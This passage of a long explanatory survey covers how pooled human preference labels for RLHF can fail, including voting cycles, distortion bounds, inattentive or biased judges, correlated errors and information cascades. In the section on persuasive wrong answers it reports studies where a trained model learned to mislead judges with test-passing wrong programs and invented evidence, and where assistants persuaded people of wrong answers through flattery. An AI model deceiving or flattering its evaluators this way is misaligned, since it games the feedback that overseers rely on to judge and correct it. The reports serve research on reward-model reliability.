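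A developer who finds no majority cycle can't conclude that one set of scores describes the data. The log-odds around the loop add up to 2.20 in the example with a clear majority ranking, slightly more than the 3 log 2 = 2.08 here, where the majorities form a cycle.

Only data can show how common cycles are in practice, and telling real cycles from noise requires a statistical test. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that, with only three judges, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the outputs approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. That result depends on a probabilistic model of how people rank things, and real judges may agree more than the model assumes.

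### How much average utility this can cost

A wrong ranking may matter a lot or hardly at all. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the best achievable average utility.

In their model, a user with utilities u(x) and u(y), each between 0 and 1, picks x over y with probability

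σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

where β is the same for everyone and says how strongly a difference in utility affects a choice. It is also the largest log-odds anyone can have, since utilities differ by at most 1. With β = 1, someone choosing between their best and worst possible outputs picks the better one 73% of the time, and with β = 5 they do so 99.3% of the time. Nobody knows the right value for real judges. Gölz and colleagues suggest about 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of picking the worst output over the best.

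If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

however many users there are. This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. More reliable choices make things worse because, as with two outputs, they reveal less about how much people care.

The formula measures how far the S-shaped curve σ departs from a straight line. It divides the curve's slope at zero, 0.25, by its average slope between 0 and β, which is 0.0987 at β = 5. A straight line would give a ratio of 1.

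To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons don't show which output is best. Suppose β = 5 and there are many outputs. About 20% of users value one special output at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special output at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair splits 50–50. The special output has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but a developer can only guess which one it is and will almost always guess wrong. The special output would have given users about 2.5 times as much utility as the one they get. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the value the majority places on the other outputs shrinks toward 0.

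Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies when each user gives several comparisons, even though patterns within one person's answers could reveal the special output. This holds for any method that seldom picks an output that loses to every rival by majority, which includes the standard method and most voting rules anyone would want to use.

The standard method does worse than the bound. If training can change the language model without limit, the method's distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 6.4 at β = 5, and for large β it is at least about β, twice the bound.

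The usual penalty for straying from the starting model allows a much worse case. Suppose there are three outputs, X, Y and Z, again with β = 5. Of the judges, 97.5% value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 2.5% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Y beats Z 3.1% of the time, mostly because the minority strongly prefers it, and X beats Z 3.0% of the time. If judges see X and Y almost only in comparisons with Z, the fit gives Y a higher score than X.

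This would be harmless if the language model could learn to write Z, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never writes Z, the penalty prevents it from learning to do so, and training selects Y over X. Average utility is then 0.025 when it could have been 0.195, a ratio of nearly 8. The same construction at β = 10 gives a ratio of more than 600, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio grows exponentially with β. If developers can also choose which outputs to pair, instead of drawing the two independently, the ratio has no upper limit at any β.

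Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem because it uses win rates directly instead of scores. It looks for a mix of outputs that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mix the language model could produce. Such a mix always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle (in the paradox with three equal groups, it is one third of each output). Since the mix wins at least half its comparisons with the one that has the highest average utility, its own average utility can't be too far below that. Gölz and colleagues show that the method's distortion exactly equals the lower bound, whatever pairs the judges compare and however tight the penalty is. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would choose X, which beats Y 71% of the time.

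That guarantee covers only the worst case, so Nash learning can still do worse than the standard method in particular cases. Among the users who split 55%, 35% and 10%, it would choose A, the Condorcet winner. If their utilities are 1, ½ and 0, the standard method's choice, B, is better on average.

These bounds are also unreliable as forecasts, because the bad populations are carefully balanced and nothing suggests that real users resemble them. The ratio depends on where zero utility is set, too. If every output in the 20/80 example gave everyone an extra half unit of utility, the averages would be 0.70 and 0.58, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2 without any change in people's choices.

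The losses measured so far are smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated a single comparison for each person, and used held-out ratings to estimate how much users would enjoy the result. They calculated the ratio separately for different groups of drinkers. In the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average ratio of 1.28, and a method that can serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Four coffees vary far less than the things a language model can write, but the study at least shows that losses from ordinary disagreement need not come near the bounds.

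The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the outputs that judges compare and the outputs that the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address the mismatch in a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares a co-author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original paper. They analyse the standard method with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be, and their subtitle calls the method "a decent utilitarian aligner". For developers, the practical lesson of the X, Y and Z example is to be careful about reusing comparisons of outputs that the current model would rarely produce.

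### One label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why the standard method works so well when it violates so many principles of good voting. They attribute its success to the fact that developers rarely have two people judge the same pair of outputs. They prove that if each pair is labeled by exactly one person, the fit ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and reproduces the whole majority ranking whenever the majorities are consistent.

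The proof follows from the Borda result. With a single label per pair, every observed win rate is either 0 or 100%, so an output's share of wins depends only on how many rivals it beat, and an output that beat them all must come first. In the earlier example, B's 90% win rate against C made up for a defeat, but that can't happen here because every margin is the same.

However, "majority" in this theorem means the majority of the recorded labels, which is one person's choice when each pair has only one label. Suppose a developer shows each pair from the 55/35/10 example to a different randomly chosen user. A beats both rivals with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. B does so with probability 0.45 × 0.90, or about 41%. C does so 4.5% of the time, and in the remaining 25% of cases the labels form a cycle and all three outputs tie. The scores fit the labels correctly each time, but they are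 more likely to put B first than A, even though most users prefer A to either rival.

If one person labels all three pairs, as when OpenAI's contractors ranked a whole set of outputs, A comes first 55% of the time. That is better, but the fit then reproduces only one contractor's opinion.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If there are thousands of similar prompts, each with its own version of A, B and C and one label for each pair, then no two people judge the same pair and the assumption holds. But a model that treats the prompts alike will in effect pool the labels, so the win rates are again 55%, 55% and 90%, and B comes first. The theorem's guarantee covers a table of separate scores for each prompt, which is not what developers train.

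Some failures remain even for a single prompt. Xiao and colleagues describe three labels that form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The fitted scores are all equal, although every recorded comparison of A and B favours A. They also call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels, and the agreement would disappear if developers collected several labels per pair.

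For that situation they propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This amounts to Copeland's voting rule, and it would put A first in the example. It is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to follow the majority's preference. It is harder to defend if the target is average utility, because it treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. That discards the size of each win rate, which was the only evidence of how strongly people felt.

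### Whether a richer model helps

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why a larger reward model that distinguishes outputs more finely can't solve the problems that disagreement creates. A reward model first turns each output into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from that list, so two outputs with the same representation must get the same score.

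A reward model's excess loss is the amount by which it falls short of predicting the win rates perfectly. Dong and colleagues split this loss into two parts that add up to it exactly. The embedding loss comes from treating different outputs as the same, and the agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single score can express. A finer representation lowers the embedding loss, but it also gives the model more comparisons to fit, and some of these will conflict.

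The smallest example is a cycle of three outputs, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. A crude representation that can't distinguish the first output from the third must predict an even split between them, although the first actually beats the third only one third of the time. A finer representation distinguishes all three outputs, but a single reward score for each still can't reproduce the cycle.

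In this example, the finer representation has the same total loss as the crude one. Under the crude representation, the conflicting comparisons average out to an even split, and all the loss is embedding loss. Under the finer one, the best available scores are equal, so the prediction is again an even split everywhere, but all the loss is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues also report experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they made the representation finer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They conclude that both very crude and very rich representations can be poor choices.

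The theory supports this conclusion only in part. A finer representation that keeps every distinction a cruder one makes also allows any scores the cruder one allows. So with unlimited data and a free choice of scores, refining the representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss. If an intermediate level of detail works best, the reason must be something else, such as limited data, the fitting procedure or a restriction on the scores.

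Splitting the excess loss into embedding loss and agreement cost still helps a developer decide what to do about a reward model that predicts people's choices badly. If most of the excess is embedding loss, a better underlying language model will help. If most of it is agreement cost, the language model already captures the differences between outputs, and the developer has to either choose whose preferences the score should follow or stop using a single score.

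## Differences the judges miss and errors they share

Pooled preferences can fail to reveal true quality even when judges have the same tastes, would reach the same verdict after careful thought, and never see one another's choices. In this section, true quality means that careful verdict or, in experiments with known answers, correctness. Judges who read quickly can miss the difference that matters, and if they all miss it, adding more judges like them won't reveal it.

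### A model of limited attention

Xing adds two quantities to the Bradley–Terry model. When a judge compares output A with output B,

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ.

Here the real difference, Δ, is how much more the judge would value A than B after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier, β, sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. It can't be negative, and at zero the difference has no effect. The default tendency, η, covers whatever pushes a judge towards one output regardless of its merits, such as its length or its position on the screen. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

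The equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how closely to look by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting information. Their best policy gives log-odds of this form, where β is 1 divided by the effort each unit of information takes and η depends on what they expected before looking. So a sensible judge can have a low β. For example, checking a summary against a long lease takes time, and a worker paid by the task may reasonably trust a first impression. Xing uses the theory to motivate the equation and doesn't claim to prove that real labels follow it.

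Judges skip a lot of text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that 300 recruits had to move a mouse over the words to read them. On average, the recruits uncovered 55% of the words for long enough to read them. Some of this is harmless, because readers normally skip words like "the". But the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, and people often decided before they had finished reading.

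Judges who agreed with each other had uncovered about as much text as judges who disagreed (58% versus 57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming need not harm the labels, but the evidence is weak because judges who all skip the last paragraph can agree about an answer while missing the same flaw in it.

### Why an even split is ambiguous

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In a close comparison, the outputs are about equally good. In a hidden one, the difference is large but costly to see. Both can produce an even split, as they do here for two summaries of a lease with a penalty for leaving early:

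| Case | Δ | β | η | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both summaries mention the penalty, and judges read carefully | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Only A mentions it, and nobody notices | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Only A mentions it, judges barely notice, and B reads better | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 50% |

A reward model trained on any of these cases gives A and B the same score. That is correct when both summaries mention the penalty. When only A does, training on the score doesn't reward the language model for mentioning it. Xing worries most about hidden differences because they include fluent answers that subtly mislead and plans that look helpful but cause trouble later.

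### Random labels can be empty

Xing shows that when β and η are both zero, a label carries no information about which output is better, even though it has one bit of entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, and one bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss, is the most a two-way label can have. An evenly split pair is therefore not always the most informative one to label, although people who choose pairs often treat it that way because its next label is the hardest to predict.

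Suppose A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B, and η is zero. Each label then has one bit of entropy whatever the value of β. A label provides 0.16 bits of information about which output is better at β = 1, but only 0.0018 bits at β = 0.1, about 90 times less. When β is small, the information in a label is proportional to β squared, so halving the judges' attention removes about three quarters of it.

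Xing also proves a lower limit on the number of labels a developer needs. Say the developer knows that A is either better by δ or worse by δ, and wants the probability of picking the wrong one to be at most α. If η is zero and β is known, the number of independent labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

The bound follows from how similar the labels look in the two possible worlds.

1. A good enough procedure must answer "A" with probability at least 1 − α if A is better, and at most α if B is better. The probability of some set of labels must therefore differ between the two worlds by at least 1 − 2α.
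2. By a result called Pinsker's inequality, this difference can't exceed the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels in the two worlds.
3. One label adds at most (βδ)²/2 to that divergence, and n independent labels add at most n times as much. So 1 − 2α can't exceed βδ√n/2, which rearranges to the bound.

For a 5% chance of error and δ = 1, this comes to about 3 labels at β = 1 and 324 at β = 0.1. No method can work with fewer, and a simple majority vote needs 11 labels at β = 1 and roughly 1,080 at β = 0.1. A dataset's size is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer can learn from it, since a thousand labels from judges who barely notice a difference (β = 0.1) are worth about ten from judges who notice it fully (β = 1).

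The multiplier can vary a lot between people, even on a simple task. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the real differences. The multiplier, β, varied sixfold, from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. For small differences, one label from the most sensitive person would carry about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive. This β also reflects eyesight and effort, and judging angles is very different from judging essays.

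### When a slight bias is enough

Even 1,080 labels are enough only if the judges have no bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for longer answers. At β = 0.1, a real difference of one unit moves the log-odds by 0.1. If the worse output is longer, a length preference that turns an even split into 52.5% would cancel that difference. A slightly stronger preference would make the worse output win, and more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

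The choices between two outputs give only one number, the log-odds of choosing one over the other, but the model has three unknowns (quality, attention and default tendencies). That is why the 60% win rate in the earlier example could fit with either output being better. Xing points out that neither a larger reward model nor a Bayesian prior can solve this without information that separates quality from the other two.

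If judges have no default tendency (η is zero) and pay some attention to quality (β is positive) for every pair, the output that wins more than half of its comparisons with another is the better of the two, though the size of its lead remains unknown. Inattention alone can hide which of two outputs is better, but only a default tendency can reverse the result. With three or more outputs, however, uneven attention can still put the fitted scores in the wrong order.

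### Biases that fit a single score

Default tendencies would do less damage if they pulled different judges in different directions, because one judge's weakness for bullet points could roughly offset another's dislike of them. A taste for length, confidence or a familiar format is more dangerous when everyone shares it. Suppose that β is 0.5 for every pair and all the judges favour longer summaries:

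| Summary | Quality | Pull of its length | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B (medium) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| C (long) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each score is half the summary's quality plus the effect of its length. The scores rank the summaries in reverse order of quality, but they fit the choices perfectly. C beats A 62% of the time, C beats B 55% of the time and B beats A 57% of the time. The log-odds around the loop add up to zero, so there is no cyclic component that would alert the developer to the error.

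Xing proves more generally that if attention is the same for every pair and each output has its own fixed pull, then β times quality plus the pull is an exact Bradley–Terry score. Conflicting tastes can make the data fit the Bradley–Terry model poorly, but this kind of bias does not. Adding judges with the same bias would give more precise estimates of the same scores.

Expectations can also create a shared bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked students whether white blood cells in images were cancerous and checked their answers against labels from three specialists. When students knew that only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose as the group grew from one student to three, five and seven.

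This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, as with the judges who were each right only 40% of the time. At less extreme proportions, where individuals were right more than half the time, larger groups made fewer errors.

Some of the students' bias was sensible, because someone who can barely tell the cells apart will make the fewest mistakes by usually answering "healthy". But seven people following the same rule will miss the same cells. The students judged single images instead of comparing two outputs, so their miss rates don't carry over to preference data. Still, judges who expect most AI answers to be sound may overlook an occasional serious flaw for a similar reason.

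### How many independent votes a crowd is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula, due to Leslie Kish, for how much correlation reduces the value of a sample. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which correlation multiplies by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The average of n correlated votes is therefore only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 judges give the precision of 101/11, or about 9.2, independent votes. Adding more judges can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is 10.

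Even judges who never communicate can have correlated errors. Suppose each judge picks the better output 90% of the time on four fifths of all pairs. On the remaining fifth, the worse output has a hidden flaw and an attractive style, so each judge picks the better output only 30% of the time. When one judge is wrong, the pair is more likely to be one with a hidden flaw, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Across all pairs, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.34, and 101 judges are equivalent to only 2.9 independent votes.

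In this example, one judge is right 78% of the time. A majority vote of 101 judges is right on almost all the ordinary pairs and almost none of the deceptive ones, which makes it right 80% of the time overall. Three independent judges with 78% accuracy would do better, at 88%. Kish's number measures the precision of an average, so it can still overstate how well a majority will do when most judges are wrong about the same pairs.

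*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation of independent judges with similar individual error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

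Using models from different companies did not make their errors independent, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Better ways of combining the votes helped little. Even with the correct answers available to set the weights, the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

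When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether a unanimous panel is right. They also calculate that independent advisers often disagree, even when the majority is almost certainly right. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases.

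These results are direct evidence about the labels that developers collect from AI models, but much weaker evidence about labels from people. Kohli also tested the AI panel on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, and its nine votes were worth 2.0. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but the ten labels per item came from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer. If most of those people shared a mistake, it counted as correct, so the estimate leaves out the most worrying kind of shared error.

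*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on people. Raters searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and the researchers compared their verdicts with high-quality reference labels. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about 5.5 raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, that majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of only three raters would have reached 84%.

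Shared misconceptions could explain that shortfall, but so could some sentences being harder for everyone to check, which also limits how much a small panel can gain. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to hire more raters, because a larger panel helps with the hard sentences only if individual raters get them right more than half the time.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

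Training can increase the share of outputs that fool judges, because it favours whatever the judges reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model fitted to public preference data from Chatbot Arena. Training barely changed how often its answers were correct, but people given three minutes per question accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers after training, up from 46.7% before. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit and a simpler reward, acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

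The judges were still making an effort on the programming task, where they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model had learned to produce wrong programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to write, and it backed its wrong answers about the passages with more convincing invented evidence. The experiment is old and used models far weaker than today's, but the mechanism does not depend on a weak model.

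In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation were persuaded 67% of the time by an assistant that had always been right and 21% of the time by one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most associated with persuading people.

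Like the participants without feedback, people who label preference data often aren't told whether they were right, particularly on tasks with no answer key. The percentages would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options got only 47% right.

Judges can have good reason to lean towards an AI's answer and still pick up its errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time, then let them question it about law, medicine and an artificial language. Participants' log-odds for the model's initial answer rose by 1.51 on average when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. In Xing's terms, this looks like a default pull of about 1.16 towards the model's answer, plus or minus 0.36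 depending on whether it was right. The model was right on three questions out of four, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.10, so trusting it to about that extent made sense, but it also meant that people tended to go wrong where the model did.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a correct output and a persuasive wrong one, so they don't show how often that happens in preference data. Comparing two outputs may offer some protection, because a contradiction can alert the judge. In partial support of this, Recchia and colleagues found that people who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

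### Can judges be made to notice more?

However, judges' attention isn't fixed, since developers can give them more time, better tools or more training, or hire experts. Several experiments support this. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines people reviewing default judgments, which courts enter against a party who never responds. The reviewers did worse than an AI assistant when they worked alone, but with its help they outperformed it on most of the requirements they had to check. They followed some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and its good advice helped more than its bad advice hurt.

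Practice helped the raters who checked Gemini's sentences. Unassisted individuals were right 75.1% of the time in the first round of the experiment and 82.7% in the third. That gain was larger than the gain from pooling 5.5 verdicts in the first round.

Giving judges more time can also backfire. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers spend about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answers online. The freelancers became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they could have done as well by accepting every answer.

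How much a tool helps depends on what it shows the judge. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Search results and quotations from sources raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. In Xing's terms, the quotations seem to have raised β, while the verdicts mostly added a shared default tendency. Which help works also changes as judges improve. By the third round, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence did harm.

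Pooling can also become more useful when judges pay better attention. On those 280 sentences, the majority was right 71.3% of the time in the first round, when nobody had help. In a later round, when people had quotations to help them, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

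Developers may not need to rely so heavily on people to check facts. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on the full set, well above the human majority. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI's verdict was used if it was confident and the majority verdict of raters with quotations was used if it wasn't.

Some remedies reduce a shared bias without making people look more closely. Epping and colleagues tested two on a medical labelling platform that mixes in images with known answers to give workers feedback. When they raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, leaving the share among the other images at 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. They then used the known answers to correct the remaining bias in the pooled probabilities, which improved them substantially. That correction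 requires cases whose answers are already known.

Whether closer attention is worth paying for depends on how much the judges already notice. For a hard comparison, doubling β helps as much as collecting four times as many labels, so it is worthwhile if the cost per label rises less than fourfold. Doubling β can also overcome a bias that more labels would not remove. In the lease example where judges barely notice the penalty and B reads better, doubling β from 0.2 to 0.4 raises A's win rate from 50% to 65%. If nobody notices the penalty at all, doubling β does nothing, and judges may need to see the relevant clause of the lease beside the summaries.

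## Judges who can see earlier verdicts

Judges who can see earlier verdicts may stop using their own evidence, even if that evidence is good and they reason about it correctly. Their verdicts then repeat the earlier ones, and a large pool of comparisons can reflect the judgment of only three or four people. In the theory below, the better output is the factually correct one. Songs and online comments have no correct answers, so the experiments with them measure how far seeing others' choices moves people from what they would otherwise have chosen.

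### How following others can be rational

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys three decades of work on the idea and begins with a very simple model.

Suppose judges decide one after another which of two lease summaries, A or B, is accurate. Before judges see any evidence, A and B are equally likely to be accurate. Each judge has a private clue, perhaps from a clause they checked, that points to the accurate summary 70% of the time. Judges see all earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them, and each wants to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a judge follows their own clue.

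1. The first judge has nothing but a clue and follows it, so everyone later can work out what that clue was.
2. If the second judge's clue agrees with the first verdict, they repeat it. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and the second judge follows their own. Either way, the second verdict also reveals a clue.
3. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third judge starts afresh. If both were for A, the odds that A is accurate are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. A clue for B would only lower them to 2.3 to 1, so the third judge chooses A whatever their clue.
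4. The fourth judge knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, and learns nothing from that verdict. They have the same evidence as the third judge and also choose A, as does everyone after them.

An information cascade starts as soon as one output leads by two verdicts. Each later judge still has a clue about which output is better, but it doesn't affect the verdict they record.

Cascades normally form only when judges give coarse answers, and a choice between two outputs is the coarsest answer possible. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades normally don't form if each judge can report a probability. A clue favoring B would slightly lower the reported probability that A is better, and later judges could work out the clue from the change. Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it choose any number between 0 and 1 but gain only if they are exactly right, so they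 do better to copy an earlier answer that might be exact than to shift it slightly.

### How much evidence is left

The chance of a correct cascade follows from looking at the verdicts two at a time. Starting from a tie, two clues in a row point to the accurate summary with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and two in a row point to the wrong one with probability 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the clues cancel out and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the right answer with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%. Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, give the general formula for clues that are right with probability p:

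P(correct cascade) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)²).

Each round of two informative verdicts starts a cascade with probability 0.58, so a cascade starts after an average of 2/0.58, or about 3.4, informative verdicts. After ten judges, nearly 99% of groups are in a cascade, and further judges don't change the result in those groups.

| Judges, each with a clue that is right 70% of the time | Majority is right |
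|---|---|
| One judge | 70% |
| Five who judge independently | 83.7% |
| Seven who judge independently | 87.4% |
| 101 who judge independently | 99.999% |
| Any large number who see earlier verdicts | 84.5% |

Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 101 independent judges would be wrong in about one case in 77,000. If the judges can see one another's verdicts, the majority is wrong in about one case in six.

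Each judge who follows the earlier verdicts is making a reasonable choice. A late judge who relied on their own clue would be right 70% of the time, but by joining the cascade they are right 84.5% of the time. The loss falls on whoever uses the pooled verdicts, because a judge who follows the others adds no new information. A developer who pays judges only for accuracy would encourage them to follow.

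A cascade also makes the record look much more convincing than it is. Suppose the first four verdicts are A, B, A, A and the next 97 judges all follow the majority and choose A. A has then won 100 of 101 comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them would score A higher by 4.6. With independent judges, the gap would be about 0.85. The 4.6 is almost useless as a measure of the strength of the evidence, which came from only four people. The record would be the same if B were the accurate summary and the early clues happened to favor A.

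Small changes to the model can lower the chance of a correct cascade. It falls from 84.5% to about 75% if judges toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume. This is because the third judge will follow the first two when they agree, even if the second agreed only because of the coin toss.

The group does worse when the first judge is slightly more accurate than the others. If the first judge's clue is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, every later judge should follow the first even when their own clue disagrees, so the whole group is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old precaution against this. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, and some courts in the US Navy still do.

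If judges could see the earlier clues as well as the verdicts, evidence would keep accumulating and the group would eventually be right. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. If someone publishes one more clue against the leading output, the lead falls from two to one and the next judge uses their own evidence again.

Separating the judges into groups also helps. If 99 people judge in nine groups of eleven, and no group can see another's verdicts, each group is right about 84.5% of the time. The groups' errors are independent, so a majority of the nine is right more than 99% of the time.

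Real people don't calculate odds this exactly, and a complete halt to learning is an extreme case. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect learning to become very slow more often than it stops. But they cite field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information, and cases in which patients waiting for a transplant refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

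### Ranking many outputs from locked pairs

Developers usually want to rank many outputs, and a ranking can tolerate errors that would invalidate a comparison of only two. In Haddadan and Gao's model, each judge compares two of n items and sees only the earlier verdicts on those two. Every pair eventually enters its own cascade, and some pairs stay in the wrong order permanently.

If 100 outputs are compared in all 4,950 possible pairs and clues are right 70% of the time, about 768 pairs will lock in the wrong verdict. But each output's position depends on 99 pairs. On average, the best output will win about 84 of them, and one in the middle of the ranking will win about 50. Luck typically changes each total by three or four, so the best output will almost certainly finish well ahead of the middle one.

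This works because each pair has its own early judges, so their chance errors on one pair don't carry over to others. A standard reward model has some of the same protection when its ranking follows the Borda count. The protection disappears if the early judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer outputs, because their errors don't cancel out.

Counting wins can't reliably separate outputs that are next to each other in quality. If judges' clues are right 70% of the time for every pair, the best output is expected to get only 0.7 more wins than the second best, far less than the variation due to luck. A cleverer method wouldn't solve this, because swapping the top two outputs would change the odds only for the pair in which they meet, and that pair locks in the wrong verdict 15.5% of the time.

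Haddadan and Gao therefore aim for a shortlist that contains the top outputs. Their algorithm compares each output with a random sample of the others, discards the bottom third by number of wins, and repeats. They prove that, for n outputs, the shortlist's length grows only with the logarithm of n. The number of judges grows roughly as n log n, which for large n is far fewer than the roughly n²/2 pairs.

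That guarantee has little practical use for a developer. The shortlist can be as long as 8 × 320³/γ⁵ times log n, where γ is how far the clues' accuracy exceeds one half. For clues that are right 70% of the time, this is more than 800 billion times log n, so the algorithm would return every output in any realistic set. The result does show that a good ranking is still possible in principle when wrong cascades occur. The example with 100 outputs suggests that simple counting can do reasonably well at ordinary sizes, but the proof doesn't cover it.

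Haddadan and Gao use the term "stubborn agents" for judges who report their own clue whatever the earlier verdicts were. Their verdicts stay independent, so adding more of them always helps, unlike adding judges who follow the crowd. If clues are right 70% of the time, 58 stubborn agents are enough to bring the chance of error on one pair below 1%.

Using stubborn judges, who ignore earlier verdicts, on every pair would be expensive, so the algorithm first uses ordinary judges to find a shortlist and then has stubborn judges compare only the outputs on it. This recovers the exact top few with high probability, and for large n the stubborn judges make up a tiny share of the total. The developer needs to know which judges are stubborn, because their verdicts look like anyone else's. Hiding earlier verdicts from some judges would give the same independence without relying on the judges' character.

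### Parallel worlds and false votes

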